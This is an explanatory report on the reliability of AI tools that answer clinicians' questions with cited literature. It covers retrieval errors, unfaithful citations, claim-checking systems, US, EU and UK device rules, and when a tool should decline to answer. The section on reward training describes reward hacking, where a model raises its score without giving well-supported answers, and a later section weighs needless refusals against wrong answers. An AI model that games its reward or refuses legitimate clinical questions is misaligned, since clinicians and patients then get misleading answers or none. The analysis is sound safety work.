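# Safety and reliability requirements for AI tools that answer clinical questions with cited medical literature

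## How these tools produce a cited answer, and where errors enter

An AI clinical question-answering tool takes a question that a clinician types in ordinary language, searches medical literature for relevant passages, and returns a written answer with references. OpenEvidence, the most widely used in the United States, is free to verified health professionals because it carries advertising. In their product review *OpenEvidence*, University of Toronto library staff Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) describe a response as a summary of the research, a linked list of references and a box for follow-up questions.

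These tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from passages that a search step has just fetched. OpenEvidence works this way, using curated sources and explicit citations, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint that reviews early evaluations of the product. Without the search step, a model would write from its training alone and could cite papers that don't exist. RAG gives the reader real sources to open, but errors at any step between the typed question and the displayed answer can make the answer disagree with those sources.

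### Who asks, and about what

*Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, JAMA, 15 October 2026) provided the first large count of users. It covers about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Azra Bihorac's *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). About 70% of active users returned the following month in early 2024, compared with 90% in 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* The average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to 39.5.

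Patel and colleagues used a large language model to sort the questions by purpose. Clinical decisions made up 51.9% of them, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. In the sorted sample of 38.8 million questions, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that the treatment questions included drug choice, dose adjustment and drug safety. A wrong number in an answer to such a question can lead to a wrong prescription.

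Many of the questions also fell outside the asker's own field. Arab48 reported that the share ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Bihorac argues in Nonalgorithmic that a consultation helps most with such questions, but that clinicians are also least able to recognise a wrong answer to them.

Patel and colleagues measured use, so their data cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of the co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the de-identified data but did not fund the study, according to TechTarget. The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence* that the journal's publisher, the JAMA Network, licenses content to the platform. Jeannot adds that most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis and examination questions, so the largest category of real use has the least evidence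 behind it.

### One question, from typing to display

Vendors keep the architecture, base models and training of their clinical products private, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, so outsiders can describe only the steps that RAG systems have in common. The case used here to illustrate those steps is invented, including the patient, drugs, papers and numbers, and should not be used as dosing advice.

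A doctor is treating a 70-year-old woman for a urinary infection. She takes tablets for high blood pressure, and her eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate, the usual blood-test measure of how well the kidneys filter) is 25, which means her kidney function is severely reduced. The doctor wants to know what dose of drug A to give, for how long, and whether it is safe to take with her blood pressure tablets.

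The tool first turns this text into a search query, often by having a language model rewrite it, and a detail can drop out on the way. If "eGFR 25" is lost, the tool answers a question about a patient with healthy kidneys. Details the doctor never typed are also a risk, because the tool fills them in with defaults. Martyniuk and McNeil found that OpenEvidence often assumes the user practices in the United States, and that users elsewhere have to state their country to get guidance that fits it.

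The tool next searches the literature, which the developer has already split into passages of about a paragraph and indexed. The search compares the query with the index by shared words, closeness of meaning, or both, and returns perhaps a hundred candidates. It can fail to find the right paper, either because it misses the paper or because the paper isn't in the collection. What the collection contains depends on what is free to use and what the company has licensed. As of April 2026, OpenEvidence had agreements with the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane, according to Martyniuk and McNeil.

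Misses of this sort appear to be common. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged the relevance of 30,800 retrieved passages. The top-ranked passages were often irrelevant, and retrieval covered only 33% of the statements the study considered essential to a good answer. The study did not test commercial clinical tools, which may search better, but no comparable figure has been published for them.

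Ranking then cuts the hundred candidates to the handful that the model will read. A ranking model scores each passage by how well it fits the question, which has little to do with the passage's age. Suppose an old edition of the guideline on drug A gives the full dose for patients like this one, and the current edition halves it. Both editions use nearly the same words. If the old edition ranks higher, the tool will give a wrong answer with a citation that fully supports it. The developer has to prevent this by using dates, retractions, and links from each guideline to the edition that replaced it, because the wording of a passage does not contain this information.

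The same question can also produce different results on different days. Martyniuk and McNeil put one question on cervical screening to OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature on 15 April and 13 May 2026, from the same account. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. New literature may explain some of the difference, but a single test of such a tool shows only one of the answers it might give.

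In the invented case the ranking step keeps three passages:

- Passage 1, from the current guideline on drug A: at an eGFR between 15 and 30, give 250 mg twice a day, half the usual dose.
- Passage 2, from a safety study of drug A in patients with an eGFR below 30: patients can take it with most blood-pressure tablets, but potassium rose to a dangerous level in one patient in twelve, so check it on day three.
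- Passage 3, from a trial of drug B, a relative of drug A: in patients with poor kidney function, seven days of treatment cured as many infections as fourteen.

In the drafting step, the language model receives the question, the passages and an instruction to answer from them. It produces the text piece by piece, and the likely next word at each point depends on both the passages and everything the model learned in training. Because the process doesn't separate these two sources, a claim from the model's training reads exactly like one from the guideline. That claim may well be true, but the doctor cannot check it against anything on the screen.

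The draft can also leave out a fact that the retrieved passage contains. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, the models often failed to use relevant passages that the search had found, and coverage of the must-have statements dropped by nearly another 10% between retrieval and use. The paper also compares answers with and without retrieval, and concludes that RAG may not improve the output at all. If the omitted statement is a warning, the doctor gets advice that reads well but lacks its most important condition.

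Either the model writes a reference marker with each sentence as it drafts the answer, or a separate program later looks for a passage that matches each finished sentence. Both methods can put a citation on the wrong sentence. Citation support means that the cited passage, read on its own, backs the claim, while citation faithfulness means that the model used the passage to produce the claim. A program that adds references to finished text can achieve support without faithfulness.

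Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn in *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI*, the JAMA editorial published with the usage study, that a citation is not validation. According to Jeannot, they reason that a reference does not guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

The way an answer is displayed affects what the clinician notices. An interface that shortens the text or collapses part of it can hide a warning that was in the draft. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a feature that grades each published paper in an answer from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, to D, for evidence such as animal data. The grades help a reader weigh the papers, but they don't measure how accurately the answer reports them, so an answer can still misreport a grade-A review. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence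 Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* presents the platform's voice mode as a way to ask a question and hear a concise answer without touching a screen. A clinician who listens to the answer this way has no reference list in view and is unlikely to open a source before acting.

### Claims and the models that check them

To count errors, a tester needs to check each claim in an answer separately, since one answer can be right about the dose and wrong about the duration. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check as true or false on its own. "Give 250 mg twice a day for seven days" contains two claims, one about dose and one about duration. Each claim must include its context. For example, a tester can check "Seven days is enough" only after adding back the name of the drug and the kind of patient.

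An entailment checker is a model that takes one claim and one passage and assigns one of three labels: the passage backs the claim, does not address it, or contradicts it. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). The checker compares the claim only with the passage, so its label does not establish whether the claim is true. It will label a claim from a superseded guideline as backed, because the guideline contains it, and it will label correct textbook pharmacology as not addressed if none of the passages mentions it. An unsupported claim is one that no retrieved passage backs, whether or not it is true.

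Here is the answer that the tool gives in the invented case, with the label that a good checker would assign to each claim.

| Claim in the answer | Citation | Correct label | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At an eGFR of 25, give 250 mg of drug A twice a day. | Passage 1 | Backed | None |
| 2. The kidneys clear most of drug A unchanged. | None | Not addressed | True, but it came from the model's training |
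| 3. Seven days of drug A is long enough. | Passage 3 | Not addressed | Passage 3 is about drug B |
| 4. She can take drug A with most blood-pressure tablets. | Passage 2 | Backed | The potassium warning in the same passage is missing |

The support rate is the share of claims that the checker labels as backed, which here is two out of four, or 50%. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or cite a passage that does not back them, and it is also 50%. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a claim that passage 1 backs but that cites passage 3 instead would count towards both.

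Claim 3 is the hard one to catch because it shares nearly all its words with passage 3. A checker that relies on word overlap will label it as supported, which raises the support rate to 75%. The error is also hard for the doctor to spot, because the claim cites a real trial. None of the passages reports a test of how long to treat with drug A, so the tool should have abstained on that point and told the doctor that it had found no evidence.

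Claim 4 shows a limit of the whole method, which cannot detect omissions because it checks only the claims an answer contains. If claims 2 and 3 were deleted, the support rate would be 100% and the fabrication rate zero, but the woman might still go home with no plan to test her potassium. To catch omissions, a tester needs a separate list of what a safe answer had to contain.

### How reward training works

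Developers can shape how a model writes such answers through reward training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scorer, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each one a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next question.

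One widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. "Policy" is the technical word for the model in training, and the "group" is the set of answers to one question. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict what score to expect and rewards answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without the second model and compares each answer with the others in its group:

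advantage of an answer = (its score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to the kidney question, each with four claims, and the score is the support rate. The scores are 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.75 and a population standard deviation of about 0.177. The first answer gets an advantage of (1.00 − 0.75) ÷ 0.177, or about +1.41. The two middle answers get zero, and the last gets −1.41.

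In the basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so an unsupported sentence in a good answer becomes more likely along with the sound sentences around it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.95 would yield the same four advantages as the scores above, though differences that small may be only noise in the scorer. If all four answers receive the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

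The score is also the only feedback the method uses. An outcome-only reward, which depends on whether the dose is correct and ignores how the answer justified it, gives a well-cited answer the same score as one that is correct by luck. Even the support rate would not penalize the missing potassium warning. Training can then raise the score in ways the designers did not want, which is called reward hacking.

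### What the tool has to do

A tool must meet three requirements to be fit for answering a doctor's question. First, it must have a retrieved passage that supports every claim in its answer, and must omit the claim or decline to answer when that evidence is missing. Second, each citation must lead to a passage that supports the associated claim when read on its own. Third, the answer must be short enough for a busy clinician to check but long enough to include every warning and alternative necessary for a safe decision.

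## Which rules apply, and whether clinicians check the sources

Anyone who builds or buys one of these tools should first write down who will use it, what they will ask, and where they will ask it. Regulators classify software by its intended use, so the same model with the same index of papers can be a medical device in one setting and ordinary reference software in another. A statement like "answers medical questions" is too vague for classification. A usable statement would be "for licensed physicians and pharmacists in outpatient clinics who want published evidence on drug choice and dosing in adults, when the decision can wait until they have read the sources".

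### The US test for software that is not a device

In December 2016 the US Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, through a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the statute is, and software escapes the device definition only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

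1. Images and signals: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
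4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

A tool that answers typed questions from the literature will usually meet the FDA's criterion that exempt software not analyze medical images or signals. A doctor who types "eGFR 25" has entered a single laboratory result, which the FDA counts as medical information. If the developer later lets users upload a heart tracing for the model to interpret, that function becomes a device, even though the rest of the product may stay outside the device rules.

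The criterion on recommendations covers only health professionals, including nurses and pharmacists. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, so an excluded professional tool becomes a device if the vendor opens it to the public. Devices must meet FDA requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The government can also issue a formal order applying the device rules to an excluded function if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

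### What independent review requires

The independent-review criterion matters most for a tool sold on its references. The FDA recommends that the developer give the professional four kinds of information: the intended use, users and patients; the inputs the software needs; a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it; and, with each output, the relevant patient facts and anything missing or unexpected in the input. Under this recommendation, a tool that lost "eGFR 25" while rewriting the query in the invented kidney case would have to warn the doctor that its answer did not use a kidney function result.

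Two FDA examples show how the agency decides whether a tool is a device. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The FDA doesn't class it as a device because it gives the doctor the full reports of those studies, a short summary of each one's strength, the warnings from the drug labels, and an indication of which studies most closely match the patient. Another tool ranks depression treatments in much the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so the FDA classes it as a device.

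A reference list may therefore not be enough. Many medical papers sit behind subscriptions, and a clinic doctor who can't open a link is in roughly the same position as the user of the depression tool. The FDA doesn't say whether an abstract or a quoted passage would do instead. Matching studies to patients is also a demanding condition. In the kidney case, a display that named the drug and the patients in each cited study would have made the misplaced drug B trial obvious.

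The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. At a town hall on 11 March 2026, an FDA official said that software built on a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations. The agency published the transcript as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

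The word "basis" is still unclear when a cited paper supports a recommendation but the citation is not faithful, because the paper had no part in producing the recommendation. A developer could reasonably argue that the clinical evidence for a recommendation is its basis, however the software produced the wording, but the FDA has not endorsed that argument.

The FDA also advises developers to avoid overloading users with supporting information by putting the facts that matter most to the decision first and making further detail available. It says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. At the town hall, the official said the agency has no specific recommendation for how to do this testing, but may ask for the results if it doubts that a product qualifies.

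### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the recommendations criterion. The 2026 guidance moves this restriction to the independent-review criterion, as the consultancy Hardian Health explains in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review anything, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion. Many readers wrongly concluded that urgent uses were now exempt because the 2026 text dropped the restriction from the recommendations criterion.

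The boundary is not a fixed number of hours. The FDA treats a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, but its official told the town hall that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours could still pass. He also said that using software in acute care does not by itself make it a device. An emergency physician who asks which antibiotic to prescribe for a stable patient going home may have time to read a source.

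The larger change in 2026 concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA stated clearly that a tool offering a single, selected solution was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the FDA has removed this language, and calls the changes to the recommendations criterion perhaps the most significant in the revision but "also a bit confusing". They are confusing because the FDA still holds that a specific treatment output or directive fails that criterion. It now adds that it will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

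One FDA example close to this report's subject is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the change as part of the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation. Enforcement discretion protects developers less than exclusion from the device definition does, because it depends on current FDA policy, not the statute.

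The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). This is a problem for a literature tool that accepts any question, because its maker can't know in advance which questions have only one acceptable answer. The maker of an antibiotic calculator, by comparison, can ask specialists to review every possible output. In the kidney case, 250 mg twice a day may be the only appropriate dose at an eGFR of 25, but the tool has no grounds for presenting "Seven days is long enough" as the only option, because no evidence supports it.

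### A clinic question and an emergency question

A doctor might ask the kidney question at a routine appointment, with the patient stable and a few minutes to spare. An emergency physician might ask the same tool whether to give the antidote, and how much, to a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm and a high blood level of digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The FDA gives a similar example of a device, software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from the medical record and indicates the antidote for patients at high risk.

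| Criterion | Kidney question in clinic | Digoxin question in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Images and signals | Passes: the doctor types a laboratory result | Passes: the doctor types a laboratory result |
| Medical information | Passes if the sources are guidelines and peer-reviewed studies | Same |
| Recommendations | A list of options passes. A single dose fails, but may qualify for enforcement discretion | Fails: the output is a specific treatment directive |
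| Independent review | Passes if the doctor can open and understand the sources in the time available | Fails: the doctor has no time to review them |
| Likely status | Not a device, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | Device |

Enforcement discretion doesn't cover the emergency use, because it applies only to software that meets every other criterion. One product may receive both questions within the same hour, and a line in the terms of use will not stop an emergency physician from typing the urgent one. A developer that plans to stay outside the device rules therefore has to decide how the tool will handle urgent questions and state that in the description of intended use. It can also ask the FDA for a formal view through a request for a device determination, known as a 513(g), or through a Q-Submission, which is a way to discuss a product with the agency.

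### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law has no equivalent of the independent-review exclusion. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member-state representatives, issued *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The European Commission announced a revised edition in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The compliance vendor OpenRegulatory says in *MDCG 2019-11* that the revision kept the same logic but put more stress on a clearly written intended purpose.

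The Commission flowchart *Is your software a Medical Device?* requires developers to determine whether their software does more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it, and whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients. A search engine that returns a list of papers on drug A would not count as a device, because it only searches. A tool that writes a dose for a 70-year-old woman with an eGFR of 25 probably would, even if it shows every source, because it does more than search and does so for one patient.

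A product's risk class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. The law firm Bristows explains in *Deciphering Rule 11* that Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, the rule means that many dosing answers could put a tool in class III, though Bristows thinks the 2019 guidance softens it. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine the product before sale.

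AI software that is a medical device and needs that assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Freshfields. The delay does not affect the medical device rules, which apply now.

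In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software with a medical purpose. The manufacturer's stated purpose decides whether a product falls under them. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. The UK has been revising its regulations, so a developer should confirm the current risk class with the MHRA rather than assume the EU class applies.

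### What the rules leave to the developer

None of these regimes sets a permitted rate of unsupported claims, a test of whether a citation supports its sentence, or a limit on the length of an answer. The closest thing to a length limit is the FDA's advice on information overload, which gives no number. The EU and UK device rules require a manufacturer to show that its product is safe and performs as claimed, but the manufacturer chooses the measures and has to defend them.

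In the United States, a tool that meets the four criteria avoids premarket review because the clinician can check it, so no regulator examines how often the clinician would find an error. A developer could follow the FDA's advice on displaying sources and still release a tool that regularly writes answers as flawed as the invented one on drug A. For a hospital buying such a tool, "not a medical device" does not mean that anyone has measured its accuracy.

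### Whether readers check

The safety case for the US exclusion depends on clinicians reviewing the sources, but the statute requires only that the software be intended to enable them to do so. The FDA recognises the risk of automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The kidney answer could cause both. The doctor might follow it and stop drug A after seven days, and might not test the patient's potassium because the answer left that out.

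The FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support. The paper is a reasonable basis for the rule on urgent decisions, but it provides little evidence about the more common situation, in which a doctor has a few minutes and sees a fluent paragraph with numbered references.

An experiment with the general public comes closer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and asked each to type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. They randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some of those with citations got links from a web search on the answer, while the rest got links drawn at random from other participants'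 questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links, so some noticed a difference. The relevant links were the top results of a search run after ChatGPT had written the text, and the researchers do not describe checking whether those pages supported the answers. Participants were therefore responding to plausible links that had not been shown to support the answers.

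Participants checked citations in 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had at least one. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked any. Checking meant holding the mouse over the reference number, which displayed the web address, so participants read a source for at most 9.77% of the answers with citations.

Participants who checked citations tended to trust the answer less. After checking a random citation, they gave a mean trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 that other participants gave to answers with no citations. These results don't establish that checking a source removes undeserved trust, because the researchers did not assign anyone to check, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of lower trust.

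It is uncertain how far this applies to clinicians. The participants earned two dollars for a session that took a median of 17 minutes, and wrong answers had no consequences. Doctors are trained to read evidence, and a wrong answer may harm their patients, but they also have less time. OpenEvidence's active users ask an average of 39.5 questions a month. Assuming a typical answer has four references and each takes two minutes to check properly, a clinician who asks that many questions would spend more than five hours a month checking. Some will check the references for an unfamiliar drug, but few are likely to do so for every answer.

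A developer or hospital can measure this for its own tool. It can use server logs to see how often users open a source and how soon they return to the answer. It can also run a small usability study, giving clinicians answers with some deliberately wrong citations, asking what they would prescribe, and counting how many errors they catch. Such a study would directly test the assumption behind the independent-review criterion. It should include errors as hard to spot as the one about drug B.

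Showing sources is still useful. Citations give a doctor who doubts an answer more than their own memory to check it against, and they let a pharmacist or an auditor check it later. These checks can help even if few readers make them. If clinicians had opened a source for only one in a hundred of the 271 million OpenEvidence questions in the JAMA usage study, they would have had 2.7 million chances to find and report a bad citation. Those reports would help later patients if the vendor acted on them, but they would come too late for a patient whose doctor had already prescribed based on the answer. The developer therefore has to catch unsupported claims before the tool shows the answer.

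## Keeping unsupported claims out and declining when evidence is missing

The developer needs a rule that software can apply to each claim to catch unsupported ones before the tool displays them. The tool may present a claim as sourced only if a retrieved passage supports it and no current passage contradicts it. If a claim fails, the tool must drop it, find better evidence, or report that it found none.

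An entailment checker tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so it can assign any of its three labels to a true claim or a false one. The examples below come from the invented kidney case, in which the dose of drug A is 250 mg twice a day in the current guideline and 500 mg in the old edition.

| Checker's label | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
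| Backed | "Give 250 mg twice a day", from the current guideline. Show it. | "Give 500 mg twice a day", from the old edition. The check passes it, so the developer must keep old editions out of the search. |
| Not addressed | "The kidneys clear most of drug A unchanged." Remove it or mark it as uncited. | "Drug A works only with food", which the model made up. Remove it. |
| Contradicted | "Give 250 mg twice a day", when the search found only the old edition. Hold it back and show the conflict. | "She can skip the potassium test." Remove it. |

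The claim about how the kidneys clear drug A fails even though it is true, because when the tool writes an answer, nobody has established which of its unsupported claims are true. An expert would need time to establish that, whereas software can check in seconds whether a source supports a claim. A rule that allowed true unsupported claims would in practice allow all unsupported claims, and the doctor would have no source to check them against.

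Statements that cite irrelevant passages are also false more often. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, experts judged 6.2% of statements by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to be false when the cited passage was relevant to the question, and 14.5% when it was irrelevant. For GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, the share rose only from 2.9% to 4.8%.

One objection to the rule is that deleting GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages would remove about 20 true statements for every false one. Some of these losses would matter, because the search found support for only a third of the statements that a good answer needed. GPT-4o's answers still covered 62.1% of the needed statements that no passage supported, presumably from its training. A strict rule would remove useful background from many answers, and sometimes an essential warning.

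A tool can include unsourced background knowledge if it marks it clearly. It should first search again for the specific claim, since a textbook may state, for example, how the kidneys clear a particular drug. If that search fails, the tool can put the claim under a heading such as "Background, no source found". Doses, durations, interactions and contraindications should never appear there, because a prescriber may act on them. The developer should also report the number of marked claims next to the support rate. Otherwise a tool could raise that rate by moving every claim it can't support into the background section.

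### Checking an answer claim by claim

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, describe a system that carries out this kind of check on medical answers. It works in five steps:

1. Split the answer. A language model rewrites it as short claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen / may cause / gastrointestinal bleeding". Its instructions say to keep negations and conditions, so "avoid in children" doesn't become "use in children".
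2. Compare each claim with the retrieved passages. Three small medical language models estimate the probability that the passages back the claim, don't address it, or contradict it. The system combines their estimates, with more weight on the models that scored better.
3. Look the claim up in a knowledge graph, a database of drugs, diseases and the known relations between them. This yields a plausibility score between 0 and 1.
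4. Combine the two scores, but only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. In all other cases, use the text score alone.
5. Add up the labels to get rates for the whole answer.

The graph is there to catch claims that the passages seem to back but that are medically wrong. In the paper's example, an answer claims that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in these children. The retrieved text doesn't mention this, and the text check gives the claim a score of 0.93. The graph gives it 0.05. The system combines the scores with this formula:

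combined score = σ(β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score))

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), σ converts the result back to a probability, and β is the weight of the text score. The two logits are about 2.59 and −2.94. The paper gives a combined score of 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26, so the graph score counts nearly three times as much as the text score. The system rejects the claim.

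The names of the answer-level rates can mislead a buyer. Ji and colleagues call the support rate "faithfulness." Their hallucination rate counts only contradicted claims, so a claim that no passage addresses doesn't raise it. In the invented kidney example, the hallucination rate would be zero even though half the answer's claims lacked support. A third rate is the share of drug-disease and drug-side-effect claims that the system labels as contradicted, counting only claims it could link to the graph.

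Ji and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions. One set, PubMedQA, contains research questions built from paper titles, and the other three contain consumer health questions, some from a Reddit forum. None of the sets consists of questions that clinicians asked at work. Three medical language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 produced the labels that the small checking models were trained to reproduce.

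The checkers agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of labels but did poorly on the two that matter most for safety, "backed" and "contradicted". F1, scored out of 100, is high only if a checker finds most of the claims that deserve a label and rarely applies that label to others. The checkers' F1 was 52.8 for "backed" and 41.3 for "contradicted", compared with 95.0 for "not addressed". If such a checker decided which claims to show, it would delete many sound claims and show many unsound ones.

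GPT-4.1's labels are also uncertain. When Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same claims, the two models agreed on 96.2% of labels for PubMedQA but only 32.1% for the Reddit questions. A checker trained on either model's labels can't be more reliable on such questions than those labels are.

Gaps in the knowledge graph create false alarms. In the study, the system labelled 34.2% of claims as contradicted when it used a graph covering 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims, and 25.2% when it used one covering 94.2%. The rule in step 4 limits these false alarms by letting the graph affect the result only when it conflicts strongly with a confident text score. New drugs are the most likely to be missing from a graph, and doctors have particular reason to look them up.

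The evidence from human judges for adding the graph is hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where the graph changed the verdict, it raised agreement with the judges from 63.4% to 69.8%. But at most one of two differing verdicts can match the human label, so the two percentages can't add up to more than 100% on these claims. They add up to about 133%, so they must measure something other than what the paper states.

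The system is fast and cheap enough to run on every answer before display, at about 0.3 seconds and $0.0004 per claim, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. Ji and colleagues recommend it as a screening aid with human oversight in high-stakes settings, which suits its accuracy. A developer who adopts the design should store the text label and the graph warning separately, because a combined score would not show which check failed. The text label shows whether a passage supports the claim, and the graph warning signals that the claim may be false.

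### When the tool should decline

If the tool removes every unsupported claim, some answers will have little left. The tool should tell the doctor what it removed. If it silently deleted the claim about seven days of drug A, the doctor would have to guess whether it had checked the length of treatment. A partial answer that states what is missing is usually more useful than a refusal to answer the whole question.

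Researchers describe the choice between answering and declining with two rates, which Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define formally:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

error among answered = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

The tool gives each draft answer a confidence score and shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. If higher scores go with more accurate answers, it also lowers the error rate among the answers shown. Neither rate means much alone, because a tool that answers only one easy question in a thousand can make no errors and still be useless.

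Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to a tool and saves every draft, including those the tool withholds. Experts judge 850 drafts right and 150 wrong. These invented figures show what two thresholds would do:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 900 | 600 |
| Right answers shown | 810 | 588 |
| Wrong answers shown | 90 | 12 |
| Needless refusals (the draft was right) | 40 | 262 |
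| Justified refusals (the draft was wrong) | 60 | 138 |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Error among answered | 10% | 2% |

The higher threshold prevents 78 wrong answers and adds 222 needless refusals, or about 2.8 refusals for each error it prevents. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That seems a safe assumption for dosing questions but may not be for questions about a drug's history. A needless refusal can also do harm, because the doctor may turn to memory or to a general chatbot with no sources.

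The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If p is the probability that the draft is right, W is the harm from a wrong answer and R is the harm from a needless refusal, then the expected harm is (1 − p) × W if the tool shows the draft and p × R if it withholds it. The tool should therefore answer only when p is greater than W ÷ (W + R). If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as a needless refusal, p has to be above about 91%.

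Some research scores weigh wrong answers and abstentions in ways that don't suit medicine. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining. On the invented figures, this scoring favours the lower threshold by 720 points to 576, despite its 90 wrong answers. Plain accuracy is worse still, because it rewards guessing. Abdaljalil and colleagues, by contrast, attach no penalty to abstention, which works only if the tool must also answer a minimum share of questions.

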